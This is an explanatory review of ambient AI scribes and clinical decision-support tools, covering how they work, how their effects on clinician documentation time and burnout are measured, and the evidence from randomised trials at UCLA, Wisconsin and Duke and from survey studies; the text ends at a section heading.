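# Ambient AI scribes and decision support in clinical care: effects on workload and efficiency, use with few resources, and the risks of systems that keep learning

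## How ambient scribes and decision-support tools work, and how their effects are measured

An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note from it. The clinician then checks, corrects and signs the draft. Decision support is an older type of software that gives warnings or advice about a particular patient's diagnosis, tests or treatment. Both depend on the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system in which clinicians write notes, order tests and prescribe.

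Scribes grew out of dictation and transcription software. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) describes three stages of development, using a scheme from earlier work by Coiera and colleagues. In the first stage, people write the record themselves with the help of dictation and templates. In the second, software turns the conversation into a summary and people correct it. In the third, software documents the visit alone and involves a human only for exceptions. According to the paper, health care has moved into the second stage within about three years, helped by the spread of large language models (LLMs), neural networks that generate text by predicting the next word.

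### The time that goes into the record

For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the average American physician spends 5.8 hours active in the EHR, including 2.3 hours writing notes. Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues (2024), in *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, took these figures from the logs of 200,081 physicians in late 2021 and early 2022, all using software from Epic, the largest US vendor. Infectious disease specialists averaged 8.4 hours and anaesthetists 2.5. EHR time partly overlaps with patient care, since doctors often type while the patient talks. About two fifths of it falls outside clinic hours.

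*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, higher figure from clinicians at five US academic health systems, followed between 2023 and 2025. Before adopting a scribe, clinicians spent 7.36 hours in the EHR per eight scheduled hours, including 2.68 hours on notes and 3.53 hours outside the schedule. Those who did not adopt one spent nearly the same amount of time. Doctors' own estimates also suggest heavy EHR use. In a 2024 survey, 22.5% of physicians estimated that they spent more than eight hours a week on the EHR outside normal working hours (Berg, *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home*, 2025).

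The claim that doctors spend half their day at the computer is now dated. It comes from a 2016 time-motion study, in which observers timed what physicians did. Physicians spent 27% of the office day face to face with patients and 49% on the EHR and desk work, which also took one to two hours of their personal time each night, according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *Physicians spend nearly twice as much time on EHR/desk work as patients*.

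### How many clinicians use scribes

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February of that year, 28% of the US physicians surveyed reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. That category includes more than ambient scribes. The survey's headline figure of 81% is broader still because it includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered; 72% used at least one AI tool.

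*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025. It defined adoption broadly, counting a hospital if its parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one. After adjustment for other characteristics, adoption was 70.2% among non-profit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit ones, and it was lower outside metropolitan areas and at hospitals with low operating margins.

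Two surveys of British general practitioners (GPs) give very different estimates of scribe use. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 14% of 1,003 GPs were using a scribe in August 2025. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026), 40% of 598 GPs were using one, and another 23% had tried one and stopped. The second survey's respondents were younger than GPs overall, but weighting the sample raised the figure to 43%, so the gap probably has more to do with timing or with how each survey found its respondents. Neither figure is strong evidence on its own. Current users in the second survey also varied in how often they used the scribe, from 5% to 100% of consultations, with a mean of 60%.

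### One consultation, from consent to signature

For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) interviewed 45 people and observed clinics during a National Health Service (NHS) pilot in the English Midlands. In the consultations they describe, the clinician first greets the patient and asks for consent. If the patient agrees, the clinician starts recording on a phone or desktop computer close enough to pick up both voices, and mostly stops typing.

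Consent is already a weak point. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, cites research in which 81.6% of patients agreed after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% agreed after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. A high consent rate may therefore reflect a short explanation. Some patients also said they would withhold information while the scribe was running, and a later check of the note could not reveal what they had left out. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, only 63% of scribe users routinely sought consent.

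An ambient scribe works only from sound, so if a doctor examines an abdomen in silence or asks a question without saying why, it has no information for that part of the note. Clinicians in the Midlands pilot had to add drug doses, pieces of history, and codes that nobody had said aloud. Several adapted by narrating their thinking, and one GP described doing so "as if there was a ghost in the room". Some found that this also made their reasoning clearer to the patient, while others found it mechanical.

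Automatic speech recognition then converts the recording into text. The usual yardstick is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + inserted words) ÷ words in a correct transcript

Professional human transcribers have a word error rate of around 6%, and O'Kane and colleagues cite systems that do better on dictated dental records. Noise, several speakers and unfamiliar accents raise the rate, and studies have found higher rates for Black patients than for white ones. The rate also doesn't reflect how serious an error is, because the formula gives every word the same weight. In one test, a system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Confusing "did" with "did not" barely changes the rate, and neither does omitting an "mm-hm" that may have been the patient's only answer to a question.

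The software transcribes the conversation and works out which speaker said each line, a step known as diarisation. A mistake at this step can attribute a relative's symptom to the patient. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, users encountered errors most often in consultations with more than two people.

Next, an LLM drafts the note from the transcript, a template and sometimes information already in the EHR. Unlike transcription, which only has to match what people said, drafting requires deciding which parts of the conversation matter. The draft can contain hallucinations, which are content with no basis in the consultation, or omissions, where relevant content is left out. In comparisons of several scribes on the same encounter, summarised by O'Kane and colleagues, only 35.8% of statements were consistent across the scribes. Because one recording can also generate a referral and a letter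 to the patient, a single mistake can appear in several documents.

The draft appears within about a minute of the end of a 15-minute visit, and the clinician has to check it, largely from memory. This effort is called the verification burden. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, connect it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating a task leaves people to monitor the machine, which they don't do very well. Polished prose makes it even harder to stay critical. Omissions are harder to catch than hallucinations because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, and in the Midlands pilot the editing offset the expected productivity gains. AI notes can also take longer to read at the next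 visit. One GP needed five minutes to read an AI summary of the previous consultation, compared with 20 seconds to glance at the GP's own brief notes.

Finally, the clinician signs the note and it enters the record. This happens inside the EHR if the scribe is integrated, but with a stand-alone scribe the clinician has to copy and paste the note, which adds work and another chance of error. Products differ in how long they keep the audio. Once it is deleted, nobody can replay the visit to settle a dispute about the note.

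### Decision support, and products that do both

A decision-support tool takes the recorded facts about a patient, such as symptoms, test results and current drugs, and returns comments on them, for example that two prescriptions interact, that a child's results suggest sepsis, or that a plan lacks a test. Unlike a scribe's draft, which is supposed to contain only what happened in the room, these comments are useful when they add something that nobody in the room had thought of.

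An error in a scribe's draft note puts a false statement into the record, while a bad recommendation from a decision-support tool may change treatment directly or have no effect because the clinician ignores it. Clinicians who see frequent false alarms learn to ignore the good ones too, which is called alert fatigue. Gong and colleagues cite a usability study of a paediatric sepsis model that found more alert fatigue and a higher perceived workload, although its designers had hoped to reduce both.

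Vendors are combining scribes with decision support. O'Kane and colleagues list prompts about undocumented allergies, alerts on drug interactions and advice on antibiotics among likely additions to dental scribes, whose current prompts are limited. Some doctors already use scribes for decision support, which goes beyond the tools' intended use. Among current users who described their practice to Derksen and colleagues, about 9% used scribes to interpret symptoms, suggest diagnoses or check management plans. In a combined product, the advice depends on the note, so an error in the note can make the advice wrong. If the draft omits a penicillin allergy and the clinician misses the omission, the prescribing check that follows cannot take the allergy into account.

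### Locked, versioned and continuously learning systems

A model is locked if its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same while clinicians use it. Its performance can still drift because patients, clinicians and recording conditions change.

Many products change only when the vendor builds a new version, tests it and releases it to everyone. The integrated scribe in the Midlands worked roughly like this even for small changes. Clinicians who wanted a different template had to wait for the supplier to validate and test it, and some gave up. Rewording a template alters every note without changing the model's parameters, so "locked" describes the model and not the whole product.

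The developer of a continuously learning system retrains its model, automatically or at short intervals, on data from the model's own use. For example, a scribe could learn from clinicians' corrections, and it could improve quickly if the corrections were good. But clinicians correct only the errors they notice. Any hallucinations they missed would enter the training data as approved text, and the next model would learn from them. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's output changes the data used to train it or its successor.

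The distinction matters for evidence as well as safety. A trial takes a year or more to run and publish, and its result applies to the version that the participants used. After each new release, the old result may no longer hold, and with continuous learning there may be no stable version for it to describe. Cresswell and colleagues see this as a difficulty for conventional trials, which are designed for a standardised intervention.

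### What studies measure

Most studies of scribes rely on EHR logs. Time-in-note is the time a clinician spends in the note-writing screen. Total EHR time also includes everything else done in the EHR, such as reading results and answering messages. To compare full-time and part-time doctors, researchers often divide these times by scheduled patient hours and multiply by eight. A doctor who spends 12 hours in the EHR during a week with 16 scheduled patient hours averages 6 EHR hours per 8 scheduled hours.

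Epic's log counts a clinician as active while the mouse or keyboard is moving and stops after five seconds of stillness. It therefore leaves out time spent thinking about a diagnosis or reading a long draft without scrolling, which is work that scribes create. Editing done in a stand-alone scribe's own app is also missing from the EHR log. The measured time depends on the inactivity cut-off as well. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* allowed a full minute of inactivity and reported a median of 1.3 hours of EHR work after a shift. A five-second cut-off would have given a lower figure.

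After-hours EHR time, or "pajama time", is even harder to measure consistently. Holmgren and colleagues counted all EHR time on days without appointments and, on other days, any time more than 30 minutes before the first appointment or after the last. Under this definition, work done in an afternoon set aside for paperwork counts as after-hours work. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* applied two common definitions to the same 71 Canadian doctors. One gave 24 to 40 minutes a day, depending on the group, and the other gave 32 to 55.

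Direct observation fills some of these gaps. For *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, Deeds, Hagan and colleagues (2025) watched 211 visits at US veterans' clinics over video and screen-sharing. Clinicians spent 35% of an average in-person visit working in the EHR. The observer could hear the conversation and see gestures and eye movements, which logs don't record. But the method is laborious, the sample was 23 clinicians, and people may behave differently when someone is watching.

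Counting visits shows whether saved time leads to more appointments, but not how sick the patients were or whether the visits helped them. Some US physicians fear that they will be given more patients if the tools save them time. A tool may still be useful if the number of visits stays the same but doctors go home earlier.

Researchers use questionnaires to measure how the work feels. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate mental demand, time pressure and effort, among other things. Burnout is scored with instruments such as the Professional Fulfillment Index and the Mini-Z, which ask about exhaustion and detachment from work. Questionnaires capture experiences that logs cannot, but respondents know that they have been given a new tool and may want to keep it. Burnout scores can also change independently of time saved. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study,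 told Mass General Brigham's news service, in *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, that the minutes saved were unlikely to account fully for reported changes in burnout. None of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed measured verification burden with a validated instrument.

Note quality is measured with dedicated instruments. Drafts tend to score better on organisation than on accuracy, so a note with a good average score can still contain a dangerous sentence. The largest gap is in measuring effects on patients. Leung and colleagues found that most research relies on clinicians' impressions of the patient's experience, and that nobody systematically collects data on harm attributable to scribes.

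### How studies separate the tool from everything else

The simplest design is the uncontrolled before-and-after study, which compares the same clinicians before and after they start using a scribe. It cannot separate the scribe's effect from other changes over the same period. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' note-writing time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Among non-users in the same setting, it fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so more than half of the apparent saving also occurred without the tool. Before-and-after comparisons of burnout have the same problem. The share of US physicians reporting at least one symptom of burnout fell from 48.2% in 2023 to 41.9% in 2025, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Physician burnout falls for third year in 2025 to 42%*, so a hospital that surveyed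 its staff at both dates might have seen an improvement even without adopting a scribe.

Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, adopters' documentation time per eight scheduled hours fell by 0.11 hours, from 2.68 to 2.57, while non-adopters' rose by 0.11, from 2.55 to 2.66. The difference is 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. After adjustment for visit numbers, calendar month and stable differences between clinicians, the estimate was 16.0 minutes. A before-and-after study of the adopters alone would have found a fall of under 7 minutes. The method assumes that, without the scribe, documentation time would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can check whether the two groups had similar trends before adoption, but they cannot confirm that those trends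 would have continued. The assumption could fail if clinicians who volunteer for a scribe were about to change their habits anyway.

That estimate of 16.0 minutes had a 95% confidence interval of 13.7 to 18.3. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average effect. This interval is narrow and far from zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. If it had run from a saving of 34 minutes to a loss of 2, the same estimate would have been compatible with no effect. The interval accounts only for chance, so if the adopters differed from their colleagues in some way that mattered, the estimate would be biased even with a narrow interval.

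A pooled average does not predict the effect at the next hospital. Gong and colleagues pooled three before-and-after studies and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved with ambient scribes. The confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.25 to 0.86, where 1 means no change. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, was 0.06 to 3.82, or from a 94% drop in the odds of burnout to almost a fourfold rise. All three studies followed voluntary early adopters.

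In a randomised trial, chance rather than the volunteers' own choice decides who gets the tool. With enough participants, the groups start out alike, even in ways nobody has measured. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic or clinician eventually gets the tool, but in a random order, so the design suits a health system that has already decided to buy it. At each date, researchers compare those who have the tool with those still waiting. They must adjust for time, because other things also change over the months as scribe use rises.

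Clinicians in both kinds of trial know which group they are in, so enthusiasm or disappointment can affect their questionnaire answers. Some clinicians given a scribe will hardly use it. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps them in their randomly assigned group, which dilutes the measured effect. Dropping them would distort the result more, because the clinicians who keep using a scribe are likely to be the ones it suits.

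## Randomised trials at UCLA, Wisconsin and Duke

Until late 2025, the claim that ambient scribes relieve burnout rested mostly on surveys of clinicians who had volunteered to try them. That November, the journal NEJM AI published two randomised trials, one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and one from the University of Wisconsin. A third, from Duke University, followed in 2026.

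### UCLA: two scribes against usual care

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to three groups. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got a scribe called Nabla, and the third kept writing notes as before. The trial ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. With only about 80 physicians per group, chance could have made the groups uneven, so the researchers constrained the randomisation to balance note-writing time, burnout scores and clinic days per week. According to the preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, they recruited 313 physicians through leadership referrals and department-wide emails, of whom 238 qualified.

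Time-in-note, the main outcome, fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX it fell by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise. The DAX interval includes a saving almost as large as Nabla's estimated saving, so these results don't show that Nabla saves time and DAX doesn't. In the preprint's direct comparison, Nabla was 7.8% ahead of DAX, but the interval only just excluded zero (0.1% to 15.5%).

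The saving looks small in seconds. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster. The difference is 23 seconds per note, or just under 8 minutes over a day of 20 visits. Without a control group, the estimated saving would have been nearly twice as large.

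The questionnaires favoured both products:

| Difference from the control group (95% confidence interval) | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Z, 10 to 50, higher is better | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
| Task load, 0 to 400, lower is better | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4, lower is better | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

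The Mini-Z gains are about 7% of the scale's full range. Two of the Nabla intervals barely include zero. Lukac and colleagues treat all of these secondary results as needing confirmation in larger trials.

The product with no measurable time saving did at least as well as the other on every questionnaire, which is odd if scribes relieve burnout by saving time. Perhaps a scribe spares doctors the strain of listening and typing at once, even if checking the draft takes as long as writing the note would have. Or perhaps people who have just received a tool they wanted answer more positively. The trial can't separate these explanations.

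Physicians also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

### Low use and the diluted effect

Physicians in the Nabla group used it in only 29.5% of their visits, and those in the DAX group used theirs in 33.5%. Patients' refusals explain little of this, since fewer than 10% declined. The 9.5% saving is therefore an average over all visits, about 70% of which had no scribe running. If the scribe affected only the visits in which physicians used it, the saving in those visits must have been larger:

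saving per scribed visit = saving over all visits ÷ share of visits with the scribe = 9.5% ÷ 0.295 ≈ 32%

The same division widens the confidence interval to between 6% and 58%, so the estimate is very rough. The trial analysed the logarithm of time, and dividing on that scale changes the estimate slightly, to about 29%.

The calculation assumes that having Nabla made no difference to the other 70% of notes. The 32% figure is too low if physicians who finish the scribed notes early take more care over the rest, and too high if they borrow the structure of the drafts and write the other notes faster too.

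It also assumes that the scribed visits were typical, but clinicians don't choose at random which visits to scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a scoping review, reports that doctors in one emergency department used DAX in 11.2% of eligible visits. Most of these visits were less urgent and had no interpreter, and the top tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of use. If the UCLA physicians also reserved Nabla for the visits that suited it, they would not have saved 32% by using it for every visit.

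A hospital that buys licences and sees its doctors use them as little as UCLA's did should expect something nearer to 9.5%. The 32% figure is a guess at the tool's effect when doctors use it. According to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, studies generally find the largest savings among heavy users, and most define heavy use as at least 60% to 70% of notes. Few of those comparisons can show whether heavy use produces the saving or whether clinicians who save time become heavy users.

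### Wisconsin: a staggered start with Abridge

Use was far higher at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, by Afshar and Baumann, reports median use of 71% among the 66 practitioners who tried Abridge, a scribe integrated with the Epic EHR. Forty-eight were physicians and the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. To join, they had to be willing to use the tool, own an Apple device, see at least 20 patients a week and give up any human scribe they already had.

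*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the researchers chose a stepped-wedge design because UW Health was buying the licences regardless of the trial and could not practically start everyone at once. In the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah (2024), the three groups start using Abridge in weeks 7, 13 and 19 of a 24-week trial, with questionnaires at the start and every six weeks. Everyone therefore spent at least six weeks without the scribe, and the last group used it for only six weeks.

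Practitioners wrote 71,487 notes during the trial and used Abridge for 38% of them, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. This is lower than the 71% because, under this schedule, it includes notes written before each group got the tool. Half of all the practitioner-weeks fell in that waiting period, so use of about 71% afterwards would come to roughly 36% overall.

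The trial's two main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfilment, both measured with the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index. The burnout score combines exhaustion from work with detachment from other people, while the fulfilment score covers satisfaction with the job. Because testing two outcomes raises the risk of a false positive, the researchers split the usual 5% significance threshold and tested each outcome at 2.5%.

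Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62, P < 0.001), easily meeting the trial's threshold for significance. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports that fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.28, P = 0.04). This increase would have been significant in a trial with one main outcome, but it missed the stricter threshold used here, and it is small even if the effect is real.

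The average burnout score started at 2.49, so a fall of 0.44 is about 18%. This is probably the source of the "20% reduction in burnout" in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), which a reader could easily take to mean that a fifth fewer clinicians were burned out. Afshar and Baumann also report that the share of practitioners above the cut-off for high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The effect on the average score did not appear to fade during the trial.

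Practitioners also spent about 22 fewer minutes (0.36 hours) a day on notes, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 33 minutes. The reduction in after-hours EHR time was less certain. The initial estimate was half an hour a day, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.90 hours. When the researchers excluded the highest 3% of observations, the estimate shrank to 0.19 hours (11 minutes) and its interval reached zero.

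Afshar and Baumann trace the outliers to the conversion of EHR time to a standard eight-hour day. A clinician with half an hour of scheduled appointments who spends two hours in the EHR would get a converted figure of 32 hours, because the formula multiplies everything by 16. A few such days can dominate an average. In a similar check, the time-in-note result changed only from 0.36 to 0.34 hours when the researchers removed the top 0.5%. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* still reports that the scribe reduced documentation by 30 minutes per day. That matches the after-hours figure, which is sensitive to outliers, while the more reliable estimate for notes is closer to 20 minutes.

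The trial also assessed a sample of 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97 for drawing information together on a five-point scale. Professional coders compared the diagnoses in another 6,110 notes with the final billing codes and scored the match at 6.87 out of 10 for notes written with the scribe and 5.94 for the others. Because Abridge could update its software without telling anyone, the team monitored the data for sudden shifts in performance and found none.

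### Duke: one product against another

In the Duke trial, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) compared two scribes, which *Comparing ambient scribes* calls product A and product B. Of the 160 outpatient clinicians, half started with A and half with B, and then they swapped. Each phase lasted about a month, according to Dr. Jayne (2026), in *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 3/23/26*, a column on the health IT site HIStalk. In the ten days before the swap, clinicians trained on the second product while still using the first.

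Among the 136 clinicians whose surveys the researchers analysed, satisfaction with the workflow rose by 2.51 points on a seven-point scale with product B and by 1.91 with product A, a difference of 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.90). Clinicians also spent 3.19 fewer minutes a day in notes with B than with A (1.50 to 4.87). Burnout scores fell with both products, and neither had a meaningful advantage in burnout or after-hours EHR time.

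Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that both tools "effectively reduced physician burnout", and *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a narrative review, cites the trial as randomised evidence of lower burnout and shorter note time. The design doesn't support this as well as it supports the ranking. Suppose that product A truly changes burnout by *a* and product B by *b*, while everything else that has changed since the first survey adds *t*. Then:

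change measured with A = *a* + *t*

change measured with B = *b* + *t*

difference between B and A = *b* − *a*

The subtraction removes *t*, because clinicians used the products in random order, so the season and their general mood affected both about equally. But the trial had no group without a scribe, so the change measured with A or B alone still includes *t*. If burnout fell because a busy autumn had ended, or because people like taking part in trials, both results include that improvement. *t* is not always negligible, since UCLA's control group had no scribe and still saved 18 seconds per note.

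Even the ranking has weak points. Clinicians switched products without a break, so habits formed with one could carry over to the other, and they knew which product they were using. The researchers offered clinicians with low use extra training or asked whether they wanted to withdraw, which probably improved the results for both scribes. The trial also ran over holidays, which may have disrupted usual after-hours work. Five participants reported moderate safety concerns, including words attributed to the wrong speaker and omissions from the assessment and plan.

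*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports a smaller crossover trial from 2026, in which Webb and colleagues compared DAX and Abridge in an academic emergency department. Of the 20 clinicians, 18 completed both phases. Satisfaction at first seemed higher with DAX, but after statistical adjustment, the order in which clinicians had tried the two tools explained most of the difference.

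### Surveys without a control group

The most widely quoted burnout figures come from studies with no comparison group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before they began using Abridge and again after 30 days. The proportion with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and the proportion with severe burnout from 18.4% to 12.2%. Clinicians estimated that they spent 0.9 fewer hours a week on notes outside clinic hours.

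The paper also reports the main result as 74% lower odds of burnout, which sounds much more dramatic than a fall of a quarter in the proportion affected, though both figures come from the same model. The odds figure estimates the change for an individual clinician. It is larger than the change across the group because some clinicians were so burned out, or so far from it, that a moderate shift did not change whether they counted as burned out. The 13-percentage-point fall is easier for a hospital to interpret when deciding what to expect.

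Of the 451 participants, 272 completed both surveys. One health system didn't ask about burnout, and the main result is based on 186 people. The surveys were not anonymous. Abridge sent them out at five of the six systems, and questions in the second round began with "With Abridge". One co-author worked for the company, but the two researchers who ran the statistics took no money from it and had registered their analysis plan in advance.

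Burnout among US physicians was also falling nationally, but far too slowly to explain a 13-point drop in a month. Gong and colleagues cite a steep decline, from 62.8% in 2021 to about 45% in 2023, but even that averaged less than one point a month. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. People may volunteer for a scribe when they feel especially worn out, and some of them would have felt better a month later anyway. Those who disliked the tool may also have skipped the second survey.

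Nonresponse is a bigger problem in Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore 'Joy' in Medicine*, which covers pilots at that Boston health system and at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Of the 873 users surveyed at Mass General Brigham, about 30% replied after 42 days and 22% after 84. At Emory, only 11% of 557 users, around 60 people, replied. Burnout fell by 21.2 percentage points at Mass General Brigham, while the share of Emory's respondents reporting good documentation-related well-being rose by 30.7 points.

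Mass General Brigham dates its result to 84 days, but Gong and colleagues date it to 42 days and base it on 265 clinicians who answered both surveys. Burnout in this group fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. The 42-day date fits better, since 265 is 30% of the pilot's 873 users. If burnout among the other 70% started at the same level and did not change, the fall across all users was only about 6 percentage points. No one knows whether burnout changed among those other users, but the researchers say their findings probably reflect the more enthusiastic users.

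The Wisconsin trial supports the surveys, which were probably right about the direction of the effect, at least among volunteers. Practitioners in the trial completed 99.7% of questionnaires, so selective nonresponse can't explain its result. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell by about 21 percentage points, close to the fall in burnout at Mass General Brigham, although the two studies used different cut-offs.

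### What randomisation leaves open

All three trials enrolled volunteers. UCLA recruited them through referrals and emails, and Duke took the first 160 people to return the opening survey. Randomisation makes the comparison between volunteers fair, but the trials can't show how colleagues who are reluctant to use the tool would do with it. Enthusiasts may put more effort into learning the tool, but they may also have less to gain. The Duke researchers wondered whether their early adopters already wrote notes efficiently.

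By the time Afshar and Baumann presented the trial in January 2026, UW Health had extended Abridge to 556 clinicians, who used it for 64.2% of applicable notes. That is only slightly below the trial's 71%, which offers some reassurance about use, but clinicians who request a licence are still not a random sample of the staff. The figure also does not show whether their burnout fell.

The questionnaires are a more serious problem, because every participant knew whether they had a scribe. In Wisconsin, nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed, or might consider leaving, if UW Health took the software away. This could be a sign of how much it had helped them, but wanting to keep it also gives clinicians a reason to answer generously when their employer asks about it. Those still waiting for a scribe may have rated their old way of working more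 harshly than they otherwise would have.

Gong and colleagues rate the UCLA trial at low risk of bias throughout but give Wisconsin "some concerns", partly because its participants reported their own outcomes and knew which treatment they were getting. The same was true of the burnout and workload scores at UCLA. A validated questionnaire measures exhaustion consistently, but hope or gratitude can still affect the answers. The EHR logs are much less exposed to this problem, so the time savings, though less impressive, are the firmer finding in both trials.

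It is also unclear whether the benefits last. The UCLA trial ended after two months, the longest exposure in Wisconsin was 18 weeks, and Duke's clinicians had each product for about a month. Burnout builds up over years, so trials this short could pick up relief that later fades, or miss benefits that appear only once people have learned to use the tool well. The study of five academic health systems followed clinicians for longer but was not randomised.

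### Pooling the results

In August 2026, Gong and colleagues combined the studies that had used validated questionnaires to measure workload or burnout. Their search ended in January 2026, too early to include the Duke paper. Their best-known result, a pooled odds ratio for burnout of 0.47, came from the six-system survey, the Mass General Brigham survey and a before-and-after study at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio, and included no data from the randomised trials. In the Akron study, burnout fell from 54.9% to 33.3% among 84 clinicians.

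The prediction interval for a new hospital is wider than the confidence interval for the average because it also has to allow for differences between hospitals. Statisticians do the calculation on the logarithm of the odds ratio, where 0 means no effect. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.142 for the average and a variance between studies of about 0.007, so, apart from rounding:

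confidence interval = −0.76 ± 4.30 × 0.142

prediction interval = −0.76 ± 12.71 × √(0.142² + 0.007)

Converting these back from logarithms gives the published ranges, 0.25 to 0.86 for the confidence interval and 0.06 to 3.82 for the prediction interval. Most of the prediction interval's extra width comes from the multiplier of 12.71, and little comes from the variance between studies. The multiplier is so large because three studies provide almost no information about how much hospitals differ. With the multiplier of 1.96 that applies when there are many studies, the same numbers would give a prediction interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.65, entirely on the side of benefit.

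All three studies found large falls in the odds of burnout. The upper limit of 3.82 doesn't mean that scribes quadrupled the odds anywhere, but that three studies are too few to be confident of a similar result at another hospital. The interval also doesn't correct for bias that the studies share. If volunteers' optimism exaggerated the benefit in all three, more studies of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

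The meta-analysis does include the randomised trials in its pooled result for work exhaustion, which fell by 0.35 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58). That result needs some caution too, because the third study in the pool tested an LLM that drafted replies to patients' messages rather than an ambient scribe, and the Wisconsin score covers detachment as well as exhaustion. The prediction interval again includes no effect, running from a fall of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on burnout as low, and they suspect that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

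They rate the evidence on decision support and workload as very low, the lowest grade. It consists of three paediatric studies with conflicting results. In a simulation with 32 physicians, a guidance tool called PedsGuide cut the mental demand score from 11.8 to 6.3. In another simulation, the workload score was 57.1 with a tool for managing massive blood transfusions and 64.5 with paper instructions. But when emergency staff began receiving alerts from a sepsis model in real practice, their workload score rose from 43 to 57.

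The first two studies were well designed, and the low grade reflects differences between the tools and settings more than flaws in study design. Consulting a guide during a simulated case places different demands on a doctor than being interrupted by an alert during a shift, so an average of the three results would mean little. The grade covers only clinicians' workload, not whether the advice was correct or helped patients.

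## Time, visits and revenue at five US academic health systems

The randomised trials each covered one health system for a few months. Rotenstein and colleagues conducted a larger, non-randomised study, published in JAMA in April 2026. They compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at Mass General Brigham, Emory, Yale New Haven and the San Francisco (UCSF) and Davis campuses of the University of California. The five systems introduced Abridge, DAX Copilot, Ambience or some combination of these between June 2023 and August 2025.

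The researchers counted anyone with access to a scribe as an adopter, even someone who never opened it. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to opt in, so adopters may already have differed from their colleagues. When the researchers used only future adopters as controls, to compare volunteers with other volunteers, the results were similar. Nearly three quarters of the original controls worked at Mass General Brigham, which supplied only 385 of the adopters, but leaving that system out did not weaken the findings. The estimates are most reliable for the first five months after adoption, because fewer clinicians had used a scribe for longer.

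### Where the saved minutes went

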